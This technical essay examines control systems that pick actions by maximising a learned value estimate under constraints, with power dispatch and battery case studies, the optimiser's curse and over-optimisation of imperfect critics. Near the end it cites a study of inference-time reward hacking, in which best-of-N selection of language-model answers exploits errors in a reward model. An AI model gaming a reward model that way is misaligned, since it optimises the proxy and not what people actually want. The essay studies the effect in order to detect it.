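The proposal (1, 1) exceeds the limit by 1. The nearest action within the limit is (0.5, 0.5), which is worth 2. Finding the nearest action is quick when the constraints are linear. The weakness of this method is that the distance treats both quantities alike, although a unit of a₁ is worth three times as much as a unit of a₂.

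Constrained maximisation searches the allowed actions for the highest Q-value and returns (1, 0), which has a Q-value of 3. This beats projection if the critic is right. Projection has the advantage of changing the proposal as little as possible, and not at all if it is already allowed. If the true value of (1, 0) were only 1 and the critic were right about (0.5, 0.5), projection would give the better result.

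Other simple repairs can be wasteful too. When orders exceed the available stock, Harsha and colleagues' supply-chain simulator scales them all down in proportion. In one set-up, the supplier makes 10 units per period and every shipment to a shop has a fixed cost of 50. If three shops each order 10 units, each receives about 3 and the shipments cost 150 in total. Sending all 10 units to one shop would cost 50. A solver can compare these options because its program includes both the stock limit and the shipping costs.

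### A dispatch system that discards its policy network

Shengren and colleagues' dispatch algorithm, MIP-DQN, is trained in a simulator. A policy network with added noise sets the generators and the battery, and the critic learns from the results. Only a penalty in the reward discourages power imbalance during training. The published training target contains a maximum over actions, but no solver runs during training, so the policy network presumably supplies the maximising action.

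After training, the engineer discards the policy network. Every hour, the solver finds the action that maximises the critic's estimate while satisfying the power balance and the limits on generator changes, and the system carries it out.

The data covered one year of hourly demand and solar output. The first three weeks of each month were used for training and the rest for testing, and each algorithm ran with five random seeds. The table shows results for 30 test days, with costs relative to an optimal schedule computed with perfect knowledge of the next 24 hours.

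| Method | Cost above the perfect-foresight optimum | Power imbalance (MW) | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIP-DQN | 13.7 ± 0.3% | 0 | 17 |
| TD3 | 31.5 ± 0.7% | 0.06 | 4.9 |
| DDPG | 47.3 ± 1.9% | 0.14 | 4.3 |
| PPO | 52.4 ± 0.3% | 0.15 | 4.3 |

The remaining 13.7% comes partly from the critic's errors and partly from not knowing the future. A planner working from imperfect forecasts would have helped to separate the two, but Shengren and colleagues did not include one. In a separate ten-day comparison, MIP-DQN's cost was 17.6% above the optimum, or about 1,400 dollars a day.

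Some of that money went on plain mistakes. At a peak hour, the solver used the most expensive generator when the optimal schedule did not. In a larger version of the site, with three batteries, it used the middle generator at 3 and 4 a.m. while the cheapest still had spare capacity. By the published cost curves, moving a kilowatt-hour from the middle generator to the cheapest saves at least 6 dollars. Shengren and colleagues attribute such choices to errors in the critic.

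### Where the saving comes from

Replacing DDPG with MIP-DQN makes the actions satisfy the power balance and has a solver pick them by their Q-values. Either change could lower the cost. If a policy network runs the middle generator 100 kW above what the site and the grid link can use, it wastes more than 1,000 dollars of fuel an hour. Projection could remove that surplus without using the Q-function. Shengren and colleagues attribute the high costs of DDPG and TD3 to the imbalances.

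MIP-DQN may also have come out of training with a better critic. At the end of training, before the solver was used, its imbalance was 12 kW, compared with about 65 kW for DDPG and PPO and 304 kW for TD3, though the DDPG figure is very uncertain (±99 kW).

A clean experiment would be to train one policy network and one critic together, then deploy the same pair in four ways. In the two-quantity example, the four deployments give the following actions.

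| Deployment | Action | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | (1, 1) | 4, but breaks the limit |
| Policy network with projection | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| Solver without the limit | (1, 1) | 4, but breaks the limit |
| Solver with the limit | (1, 0) | 3 |

The projected network is the most important baseline because it satisfies the same constraints as the constrained solver, so any difference in realised return comes from using the critic to choose among allowed actions. Running the solver without the limit would show how far the network falls below the critic's maximum when no constraint interferes. In the example, the network reaches that maximum, yet the constrained solver still outperforms projection, so the two effects are not simply additive. Running gradient ascent inside the feasible set, starting from the projected action, would show whether the maximisation has to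 be exact.

Of the baselines Shengren and colleagues tested, Safe DDPG is the most similar to projection. It passes each action through a trained linear layer meant to make the action safe. Safe DDPG had lower costs and imbalances than MIP-DQN early in training but then stopped improving. They compared the two only during training, and the trained layer never fully enforced the power balance. The power balance is a known linear constraint, so an exact projection would have been easy to compute.

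In a follow-up study, *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimal Energy Storage Systems* (2023), Hou, Salazar Duque and colleagues kept the training process fixed. They scheduled batteries at five points of a 34-node test grid, using Dutch electricity prices and making a decision every 15 minutes. The voltage had to stay within 5% of nominal. They trained with DDPG, TD3 and SAC, then tested on 30 unseen days.

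| Training algorithm | What chooses the action | Cost above the perfect-foresight optimum | Voltage violations | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Policy network | 34.3 ± 0.7% | 45 ± 11 | 16 |
| DDPG | Solver | 10.4 ± 0.7% | 0 | 43 |
| TD3 | Policy network | 28.5 ± 0.4% | 33 ± 2 | 16 |
| TD3 | Solver | 13.2 ± 0.5% | 0 | 57 |
| SAC | Solver | 19.3 ± 1.5% | 0 | 57 |

Hou and colleagues credit the saving to direct maximisation of the Q-function, since the policy networks failed to use all the batteries. The violation counts support this explanation. The DDPG network broke the voltage limits in about 45 time steps, and thirty days contain 2,880 decisions. If 45 is the total for the whole test, as the rate of one or two violations a day at the end of training suggests, the network's actions were already within the limits more than 98% of the time. Correcting the rest could hardly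 cut costs by 24 percentage points. At the power site, the balance constraint applies every hour, so it may account for much more of the saving there.

The ranking of the algorithms also changed, since TD3 had the better policy network but DDPG's critic worked better with a solver. A team that plans to deploy a solver should therefore compare critics with the solver running, rather than rely on the policy networks' results.

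In supply chains, choosing actions with the solver has sometimes earned less than using the policy network. In *Safe Deployment of Reinforcement Learning Using Deterministic Optimization of Trained Neural Networks*, Burtea and Tsay simulated a three-level chain with delivery delays, uncertain demand and limited storage at each site. Their training method already used a solver to find high-valued actions that satisfied the constraints, and the policy network learned directly from those actions, unlike CAQL's. They then deployed each critic in two ways, either through its policy network or through a solver constrained by the storage limits. They call the second method SAFE.

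The policy network earned 433.9 ± 23.9 and incurred penalties of 40.3 for exceeding the limits. SAFE earned 365.0 ± 35.4, about 16% less, with no penalties. Even after subtracting its penalties, the policy network earned more, at about 394. Part of the difference may be unavoidable when staying within the storage limits. The solver may also have chosen actions that the critic overvalued, since Burtea and Tsay found that the critic overvalued some actions in one version of their training, at least early on. Or the solver may have missed the maximum if it was a local optimiser such as IPOPT, which they mention as one option. They did not test these explanations.

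SAFE was nevertheless the only method with no penalties. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that limits the expected total violation during training, earned 359 and had the largest penalties, at 48. A limit on the expected total allows large violations at some times if they are small at others. The policy network also broke the limits, even though it had learned from solver actions that stayed within them.

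The inventory results of Harsha and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the solver does more than ensure feasibility. Their simulator repaired every excessive order, so the competing methods' shipments also stayed within the available stock. With scarce supply, the solver's advantage over PPO was 0.8% with three shops, 9.6% with ten and 28.5% with twenty, although the results with twenty shops varied widely between runs. Choosing well within the limits seems to matter more as the number of decisions grows. Here too, however, the methods were trained differently.

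None of these studies compared a solver with an exactly projected policy network from the same training run. Such a comparison could use *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), a set of industrial benchmarks with structured constraints and mixed-integer decisions.

### A critic trained on other actions

MIP-DQN trains its critic on the policy network's actions with added noise. At deployment, the critic has to rank many actions the policy network would never have taken, and its estimates for those are less reliable.

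*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the same mismatch in robot safety. A critic that learns from a cautious policy is trained mostly on cautious actions, such as not grasping a bag. At deployment, it has to estimate whether dragging the bag along the table is safe, with few such attempts in its training data.

At the power site, the penalty for imbalance partly reduces the problem by pushing the policy network's total output towards demand. The data therefore cover roughly the right totals, but they may cover only a few ways of dividing each total. Suppose the network always meets a demand of 500 kW with 150, 250 and 100 kW from the three generators. The critic then has little data on cutting the first generator to 50 kW and discharging the battery at 100 kW. Gaps like this could explain why the solver sometimes used an expensive generator, but nobody checked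 how often those combinations appeared in the data.

The amount of old data the system keeps also matters. Early in training, a policy network acts almost at random, which gives the critic a wider range of actions to learn from. Shengren and colleagues' algorithms had all converged by 400 episodes of 24 hours, or 9,600 transitions. Their memory held 50,000 transitions, so it still contained the early actions. Hou and colleagues used a memory of the same size, but they trained for around 1,000 episodes of 96 steps, so newer data had overwritten the earliest actions by the end.

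The critic's values are also still estimates of the return when the policy network chooses every later action. If the network tends to fall short of demand at the evening peak when the battery is low, the critic gives a lower value to any afternoon action that drains the battery. The solver will then keep charge in reserve, even if it could meet the peak with the generators.

SAC adds another distortion because its critic's estimates include a bonus for the policy's future randomness, which a deterministic solver never receives. Hou and colleagues suspect that SAC's update rule contributed to the higher costs of their SAC version.

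With hard constraints, the policy improvement theorem no longer always applies. If the network's action breaks a limit and the penalty is too small, the best allowed action can have a lower true value than the network's action, so the theorem's condition fails. Switching to a solver that enforces the limit may therefore lower the return, even with a perfect critic.

Letting the solver choose actions during training would reduce the mismatch. Shengren and colleagues mention this option and note that it would lengthen training. With a good simulator, an engineer could wait until the end of training, then run the solver for some episodes, add the results to the data and continue training the critic with the solver's actions in the targets. The critic would then learn the value of the solver's actions when the solver also chooses the later ones. Learned limits on actions outside the data are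 another remedy and need no new data.

### What the constraints guarantee

When the solver returns a solution, the action satisfies every constraint in the program, up to a small numerical tolerance. This holds for any critic, even on days unlike any in the training data. A critic with random weights would also have produced zero power imbalance in the 30-day test. The absence of violations is therefore no evidence that the system chooses good actions, so an evaluation has to report costs separately.

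The guarantee covers only the limits included in the program. The program that Shengren and colleagues published includes the power balance and the limits on changes in generator output, but not the limits on the battery's stored energy. Hou and colleagues include these limits in theirs. Without them, a program could return a discharge command for an empty battery, unless the bounds on the battery's power change with its charge.

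A constraint can also be based on a wrong model. Voltages depend nonlinearly on the batteries' actions, and the equations involve the resistance of every line. Hou and colleagues list the voltage limits in their program but not these equations, which a linear program could only approximate. The limits held at every step of their simulation, but if the line data for a real grid were outdated, the solver could report a schedule as feasible when it would break the voltage limits.

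Timing causes similar errors at the power site. If the solver schedules an import of 25 kW and demand rises by 10 kW within the hour, the site needs 35 kW from a link that can supply only 30 kW. Tightening the written limit to 20 kW would leave room for such an increase, at some extra cost.

Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint, or the solver finds none before the deadline. Engineers should decide in advance what the controller does in each case. They can keep the machines' physical limits strict but allow violations of the power balance, with a very large penalty in the objective. The problem then still has a solution, and the violation is as small as possible. If the solver returns nothing, the controller can use a stored fallback action.

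An action that satisfies every limit now can also make the limits impossible to satisfy later. Suppose the power site needs 300 kW this hour and 700 kW next hour, and the battery has 100 kWh left. The three generators can raise their combined output by at most 400 kW from one hour to the next. Running them at 300 kW now and saving the battery lets them supply all 700 kW next hour. Running them at 200 kW and emptying the battery also meets this hour's demand, but next hour the generators can supply at most 600 kW and the grid link can supply 30 kW, which leaves the site 70 kW short. Both actions satisfy every constraint in a one-hour program, so only the critic's estimate of future penalties can lead the solver to avoid emptying the battery, and that estimate may be wrong.

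An engineer who can put an upper limit on next hour's demand could add a constraint for this case:

generator output now + 400 + 30 + power the battery can still supply ≥ highest demand next hour

This rules out emptying the battery, since 200 + 400 + 30 + 0 is only 630. It doesn't account for each generator's maximum, and it covers only the next hour, so the site could still have problems in the hour after that.

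A stronger property, recursive feasibility, means that a system that can satisfy its constraints now can also do so at every later step. Wüthrich, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging RL and MPC for mixed-integer optimal control*, prove that this property holds for a system that plans Formula 1 races. A policy network chooses the discrete actions, such as when to make a pit stop. Model predictive control sets the continuous ones, such as how much energy to use, by planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again. The learned critic can estimate the cost beyond the end of the plan.

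Every plan must end in a set of states where a known control rule can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. At the next step, the remainder of the old plan plus one action from that rule is again a valid plan, so the optimiser always has at least one solution.

The proof relies on two assumptions that would not hold for the power site as it stands. Wüthrich and colleagues assume that the model predicts the next state exactly, but the site's demand is uncertain. They also assume that, whatever discrete choice the policy network makes, some continuous action keeps the system within its limits. This is true of a pit stop because it affects only the race time. Switching off the site's largest generator could leave too little capacity to meet demand, so a policy network could not safely make that choice on its own.

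## How maximisation selects errors in the value estimate

A system can satisfy every constraint and still choose a poor action, because the critic often overvalues the action with the highest estimate. This can happen even if the critic's errors average to zero.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an operator estimates the values of three battery schedules that are in fact equally good. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so each is right on average. But the operator picks the schedule with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too high by 0.85σ on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and suggested that it may be one reason decision makers distrust the analyses they receive.

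The effect grows with the number of options:

| Equally good actions | Average overestimation of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

The growth is slow, since going from 100 actions to 1,000 adds only 0.73σ. More data helps slowly too. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, prove that when rewards are normally distributed, the overestimation is at least a constant times

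σ √(log k) / √N

where k is the number of actions, σ is the spread of the rewards and N is the number of times the learner has tried each action. Halving this lower bound takes four times as much data.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, had already described the problem for Q-learning. They assumed that errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the highest estimate is then too high by

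ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

on average, which is two thirds of ε for five actions and never more than ε. The overestimation disappears if the best action is so far ahead that its range of possible estimates does not overlap with any other. Thrun and Schwartz expected little overestimation in board games, where few moves are good, and a lot in navigation, where many small movements are about equally useful. Dispatch resembles navigation in this respect, because running a generator at 201 kW is worth almost the same as running it at 202 kW.

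The independence assumption doesn't hold for a neural network, though. Its errors at 201 and 202 kW are nearly identical, so the power site's 3.7 billion settings, in steps of 1 kW, have far fewer than 3.7 billion independent errors. The table shows how the overestimation grows, but not how large it will be for a particular critic.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, measured the effect in a problem with a single state where every action had a true value of zero. After 10,000 updates, the highest estimate was above zero in every run they report, and it was higher with 80 actions than with 20. Part of the increase probably comes from less data per action, since the same 10,000 updates covered four times as many actions.

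### Overestimation without a worse choice

The operator with three equally good schedules is disappointed by the result but has lost nothing, because the other two were just as good. Searching more widely can improve the true value of the chosen action even as the overestimation grows. Suppose the true values of the actions have a standard deviation of 1, and the error in each action's estimate also has a standard deviation of 1.

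| Actions compared | Estimate of the chosen action | True value of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of each estimate is error, so the overestimation more than doubles from the first row to the last, as does the true value. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the action with the highest estimate is still the best guess, and comparing more actions is worthwhile.

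Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced and whose estimates have errors with standard deviation 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds that option's true value by 0.85 on average. If their values are 1 apart, the average excess is 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the excess is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. Overestimation in this example is largest when the options are equally good and the choice doesn't matter, so a system whose returns fall short of its estimates isn't necessarily choosing badly.

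### When a wider search lowers the return

The choice gets worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* describes how an uncertain option can rank above a better one whose value is known more precisely.

Take one familiar action that is worth 1 and that the critic estimates exactly. There are also m unfamiliar actions that are worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. An unfamiliar action looks better than the familiar one only if its error exceeds 1, which is two standard deviations. The chance of this is about 2.3% for each action. A system that picks the highest estimate earns 1 if none of the errors is that large and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is

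0.977^m

| Unfamiliar actions compared | Average estimate of the chosen action | Expected realised return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | Almost 0 |

This is over-optimisation, because as the search covers more actions, the estimated value of the chosen action rises while its realised return falls. Always taking the familiar action would give a return of 1 every time. The critic's errors on unfamiliar actions average zero, but the search selects the few actions with large positive errors.

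The result depends on the unfamiliar actions being worse. If they were worth 2, searching among them would help. At a site with competent operators, many of the untried settings are probably worse than the usual ones and a few may be better, but the estimates alone can't show which.

### Beyond the data in a small network

Real critics make errors that follow a pattern, and the pattern can lead a search further away from the data. The network that was small enough to solve by hand shows how:

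Q(a) = ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 3) + 2 ReLU(a − 5)

Suppose the training data contain only actions between 0 and 5, and the true value is a up to 3 and 6 − a beyond that. The network is then exactly right everywhere in the data. Above 5, however, its estimate is a − 4, while the true value continues to fall. The value error is

(a − 4) − (6 − a) = 2(a − 5)

so it grows by 2 for every unit that the action moves beyond the data.

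| Method | Action | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, 0 ≤ a ≤ 10 | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Exact solver, 0 ≤ a ≤ 8 | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| Gradient ascent from 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient ascent from 6 | 10 | 6 | −4 |

The solver correctly proves that no allowed action has an estimate above 6, but the action it returns is the worst one available. Lowering the limit to 8 reduces the damage, and any limit below 7 would make the solver return 3, which is actually the best action. An engineer who set the limit to protect the equipment would have no reason to choose a number below 7.

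Gradient ascent from 2 finds the best action only because of where it starts. Any start above 5 leads to 10, so if starting points were spread evenly from 0 to 10, half of the runs would end there. Making five such runs and keeping the action with the highest estimate would return 10 about 97% of the time. Best-of-N sampling from a policy centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1 is much less likely to select an overestimated action, because only actions above 7 have a higher estimate than action 3, and the policy produces one about three times in 100,000 draws.

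The network's values rise in a straight line beyond the data because none of its units switches on or off above 5. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of ReLU critics, which tend to become linear outside the data and continue whatever trend they had at its edge. If that trend is upwards, the estimate keeps rising until the action reaches its limit. The risk grows with the number of action dimensions, because an upward trend in just one of them can be enough to move the maximum outside the data.

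The paper tests this by training critics on fixed datasets of simulated robot tasks and then training a policy to maximise each critic. The figures below are action sizes, where 1 is the largest possible.

| Dataset | Actions in the data | Actions that maximise the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Pen, cloned | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, small | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, ultra | 0.81 | 0.98 |

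The maximising actions were almost at the limit on every task. Layer normalisation, a common technique for stabilising critics, hardly changed this. The experiment used trained policies, so it also confirms that a policy network can follow a critic to actions outside the data if training pushes it hard enough.

Actions near a limit can be correct, because the best dispatch often runs a cheap generator at full power. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers more direct evidence of harm. It compares several ways of using a critic's gradient to steer a policy's actions, across 20 tasks. The method that produced the actions furthest from the dataset exploited the critic's errors and did not perform well.

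### How much a value error can cost

A short derivation gives the largest loss that value errors and solver gaps can cause. It needs two quantities:

- ε is the largest value error in either direction, so that Q(s, a) is within ε of Q*(s, a) for every state and every allowed action.
- δ is the solver's optimality gap, so that the returned action b has an estimate within δ of the highest one.

Let a* be the truly best action in state s. Then

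1. Q*(s, b) ≥ Q(s, b) − ε, because the estimate for b is at most ε too high.
2. Q(s, b) ≥ Q(s, a*) − δ, because no allowed action has an estimate more than δ above that of b.
3. Q(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − ε, because the estimate for a* is at most ε too low.

Combining the three gives

Q*(s, b) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − (2ε + δ)

A single decision therefore costs at most 2ε + δ if every later decision is optimal. The later decisions have the same weakness, however. Let L be the largest total loss from any starting state. After the first decision, the system is in some other state, where its remaining loss is at most L, discounted by γ. So

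L ≤ 2ε + δ + γL

and therefore

L ≤ (2ε + δ) / (1 − γ)

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proves this for a solver with no gap. Allowing a gap changes only the second step.

Solving exactly removes δ from the bound and leaves 2ε. If the power site's critic is wrong by up to 10 dollars and the solver stops within 1 dollar of the optimum, the bound with γ = 0.995 is 4,200 dollars. Solving exactly lowers it to 4,000 dollars. Once the solver's gap is well below the critic's errors, giving the solver more time helps little.

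The loss can be as large as the bound. Suppose the site has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The first action earns 1 dollar an hour and the second earns nothing. With γ = 0.995, the optimal Q-values are 200 and 199 dollars. If the critic undervalues the first action and overvalues the second, each by slightly more than 50 cents (about a quarter of a per cent), an exact solver takes the second action every hour and loses 200 dollars of discounted reward.

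Losses are usually much smaller than the bound, because the critic rarely makes the most harmful error in every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) applies a version of the bound for state values to a small engine-replacement problem. With estimates wrong by up to 4.0 and γ = 0.9, the bound was 72.1, but the actual loss was 2.3.

The ε in the bound is defined over every allowed action, including those that no policy has tried, so enlarging the feasible set can raise it. In the example network, ε is 0 when actions up to 5 are allowed, 6 when the limit is 8, and 10 when the limit is 10. For a one-off decision (γ = 0), the corresponding bounds on the loss are 0, 12 and 20, and the actual losses are 0, 5 and 7.

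The bound also measures errors against Q*. Even if a critic estimates Q^π perfectly, any difference between Q^π and Q* counts towards ε.

### Why a low training loss is no protection

An engineer can't calculate ε without knowing the true values. Singh and Yee mention an upper bound that can be used instead, which is the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Training reduces a closely related quantity, but a low training loss doesn't guarantee accurate values, because the bound requires the largest Bellman error over all states and actions, and training measures the error only on the recorded ones.

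Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, study what goes wrong when some transitions are missing. For a fixed policy, the Bellman error at a state and action is

value error there − γ × average value error at the next state and action

If both value errors are large and in the same direction, they can cancel.

In the simplest example, one state leads to another, all rewards are zero, and the data contain only the first transition. The true value of both states is therefore zero. Suppose the critic estimates 1,000 for the first state and 1,000/γ for the second, which is about 1,005.03 when γ = 0.995. The training target for the first state is γ times the second estimate, or 1,000, so the loss is zero even though the first estimate is wrong by 1,000. Nothing in the data can correct the second estimate, and the loss would still be zero if any other number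 replaced 1,000 in both estimates.

Rawat builds a similar case from the engine problem, where the data include three of the four combinations of state and action. Setting the missing estimate 10 too high and solving the Bellman equations for the other three gives zero error on all the data, but those three estimates are between 7.4 and 9 too high. The greedy actions stay correct in this example because all four estimates are too high by similar amounts.

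Fujimoto and colleagues also tested two training methods on simulated robots. One directly minimises the Bellman error. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the targets fixed during each update, as methods with a target network do. On Humanoid, with data from a very noisy version of the policy under evaluation, direct minimisation had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error equal to 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%. The usual way of training critics therefore gives much more accurate values than direct minimisation, but its loss is no better as a measure of accuracy.

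The example network has the same problem without any bootstrapping. Its third unit is off for every action in the data, so it contributes nothing to the training loss. If w is the weight on that unit, then

Q(a) = ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 3) + w ReLU(a − 5)

fits the data perfectly for any w. The correct value is 0, but no training example can change w, so it may simply keep its value from before training. The estimate at 10 is 5w − 4, and a solver prefers it to the best action in the data whenever w is greater than 1.4.

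Testing the critic on held-out data from the same records doesn't solve the problem, because that data has the same gaps as the training data. Even a test that covered all allowed actions could miss rare errors if it reported only an average. Suppose one allowed setting in a million is overvalued by 500 dollars and the rest are exactly right. The average error is a twentieth of a cent, but the solver may well return the overvalued setting if the good settings differ by less than 500 dollars.

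### The link to adversarial inputs

Researchers use nearly the same optimisation problem to find adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained network give the wrong answer. For example, small changes to a picture of a 3 can make a classifier label it an 8. To search for such changes, a solver keeps the network's weights fixed, lets each pixel change by a small amount, and maximises the score for "8" minus the score for "3". If the maximum is positive, the solver has found an adversarial input. If the solver proves an upper bound below zero, none exists within the allowed changes.

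*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) lists the constraints for this search. Each ReLU unit needs four inequalities and one 0-1 variable, the same as when encoding a Q-function. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) presents one set of formulations for both checking classifiers and making decisions with a learned objective. The two uses differ only in their variables and objective. When choosing an action, the state is fixed, the action varies, and the objective is the Q-value.

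A solver that chooses actions is therefore also good at finding inputs that make the critic's output unusually high, even if nobody intends an attack. In one way, the Q-function is more exposed than the classifier, because the search for adversarial pictures stays close to a real picture, while a dispatch solver can search the whole feasible set.

The two cases differ in how easily people can recognise a failure. A slightly altered 3 is still a 3, so a classifier that reads it as an 8 is clearly wrong. An unusual action with a high Q-value may be a mistake, or it may be an improvement that no operator has thought of. Finding such improvements is one of the main reasons to search widely.

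### How bootstrapping spreads errors

The errors described so far affect only the decision in the state where they occur. When training targets contain a maximum over estimates, they also affect the estimates for earlier states.

Suppose that choosing the highest estimate adds an average of c dollars to the value of the next state, because of the optimiser's curse. If the estimates are already too high by e on average, the new target is too high by γ(e + c). Repeated training settles where the two are equal:

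e = γ(e + c), so e = γc / (1 − γ)

If γ = 0.995 and the task never ends, an overestimate of 1 dollar per step accumulates to 199 dollars. If the task instead lasts one day, with 24 hourly decisions, the estimates for the first hour are about 22 dollars too high.

Thrun and Schwartz found that Q-learning can tolerate only very small errors in its value estimates on long tasks. If a robot with five possible actions needs 60 steps to reach a goal worth 1, their worst-case analysis predicts that Q-learning will fail once the errors can exceed 0.0094. When they trained a simulated robot to reach a goal worth 1, even the method that worked best failed completely when γ was 0.98. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

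Döring and colleagues point out that overestimation does harm only where it is uneven. In their example, one first move leads to a set of good actions and another to a set of bad ones. Suppose the good set contains 2 actions worth 0 dollars and the bad set contains 100 actions worth −50 dollars, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 50 dollars. The highest estimate averages about 28 dollars in the good set and 75 dollars in the bad one, so the system will tend to choose the wrong first move. States with many actions may look better than they are because the maximum is taken over more errors. This could happen at the power site, where a half-charged battery allows more actions than an empty one.

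Positive errors can also last longer than negative ones. If a critic undervalues a poor action, the maximum is unaffected, so the error doesn't spread to earlier states. If the critic overvalues the same action enough to make it look best, the error enters the targets. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, May 2026) analyses positive and negative errors separately and proves an upper bound on how long each kind lasts. The bound for negative errors shrinks at least as fast as the bound for positive errors, and can shrink faster.

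Lee's example has one state and two actions that earn nothing and lead back to the same state, so both true values are zero. The first action makes up 90% of the data and the second 10%. At the start, the estimate for the first is 20 too low and the estimate for the second is 1 too high. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.05, the average updates have the following effect:

| Updates | Error for the first action | Error for the second action |
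|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 1 |
| 69 | About 0 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The large negative error in the first action's estimate disappears within about 70 updates. That estimate then becomes too high, because its targets contain the overestimate for the second action. The small positive error in the second action's estimate takes nearly 1,400 updates to halve, because that action is rare in the data and its target contains its own estimate.

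If the data never included the second action, nothing would correct its estimate, which would stay 1 too high. This error would make the estimate for the first action settle at 0.9 too high, even with unlimited data on the first action.

Lee cautions that the result compares upper bounds, so positive errors don't necessarily last longer in every problem. The result also doesn't prove that Q-learning overestimates on average.

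Using an exact solver in the targets makes off-data errors more likely to spread in this way. Suppose an earlier state leads to the one in the example network, with no reward on the way and γ = 0.995. The correct target for the earlier state is 0.995 × 3 = 2.985. A policy network that outputs a = 3 produces this target, while an exact solver finds a = 10 and produces 5.97. Evaluating the solver's action with a target network would hardly help, because that network is a recent copy of the critic and has nearly the same error at a = 10.

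Trying the action would reveal its true value, but in CAQL the policy network collects the data and may never try the action the solver found. This may partly explain why exact targets did worse on Humanoid. A system that uses the solver only at deployment keeps these errors out of its training targets, but it will still take a = 10 and receive −4.

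## Testing whether stronger optimisation is making actions worse

An engineer can test whether stronger optimisation is making actions worse by searching the same critic more and more thoroughly and measuring the realised return each time. The critic's training loss can't show whether its errors will lead a solver to choose worse actions. The CAQL results can't isolate the effect of stronger optimisation either, because each search method trained its own critic and a policy network chose the final actions.

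### A test that changes only the search

With a simulator, the test has five steps:

1. Freeze the critic after training.
2. Choose a range of search strengths, such as one sample from the policy, the best of 2, 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples, and exact maximisation.
3. Give every search the same feasible set, starting states and random events. At the power site, this means the same days of demand and sunshine.
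4. Record the estimated value of each chosen action and the return that follows.
5. Plot both against search strength.

If the best of 4 is chosen from the 2 samples already drawn plus 2 new ones, the critic's estimate for the chosen action can't fall as N grows in any one state. A useful control picks one of the N samples at random, which should perform like a single sample. Lin, Shan and colleagues ran this control on a simulated robot arm in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Random choice among 32 proposals succeeded 6.7% of the time and a single proposal 7.2%, so drawing more samples made little difference without the critic's ranking.

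The estimates should come from a fixed set of stored states. A stronger search leads the system into different states, so averaging over them would mix the value of its actions with the value of the states themselves.

A critic often estimates the return if the policy network makes every later decision, but after deployment the search makes those decisions. The engineer can therefore measure the return in two ways. In a single-decision test, the simulator starts from a stored state and executes the chosen action, then the policy network makes the later decisions. The average return over many repetitions measures Q^π(s, a), and subtracting it from the critic's estimate gives the value error. In a whole-episode test, the search makes every decision. If stronger search raises the return in the single-decision test but lowers it over whole episodes, the damage comes from using the search repeatedly.

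Replacing samples with a solver makes the search more thorough and also widens it from the policy's own proposals to the whole feasible set. A second series of samples, drawn uniformly from the feasible set, helps to separate these two effects.

### Reading the curves

If the estimate and the return both keep rising as optimisation gets stronger, up to exact maximisation, the critic ranks actions well enough for a solver to be useful. The engineer then only has to decide whether the gain justifies the computing time.

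If the estimated Q-value rises but the return doesn't change, either the extra search is choosing among actions that are about equally good, or its gains in some states cancel its losses in others. Comparing returns state by state shows which is happening. If the actions are about equally good, a search that uses less compute will do just as well.

A return that falls as N increases means the critic is being over-optimised. If the return rises before it falls, the critic is useful up to a point. If it falls as soon as N goes from 1 to 2, the critic ranks even the policy's ordinary proposals badly.

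Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, add a fourth shape, in which the return falls first and then rises. They study language models, where best-of-N ranks answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Their method also makes the single-decision test cheaper. Let u be the fraction of the policy's proposals that the critic ranks below a given action. Best-of-N then chooses actions with density

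N u^(N−1)

so one pool of actions with measured returns gives the expected return for every N, without a new run for each.

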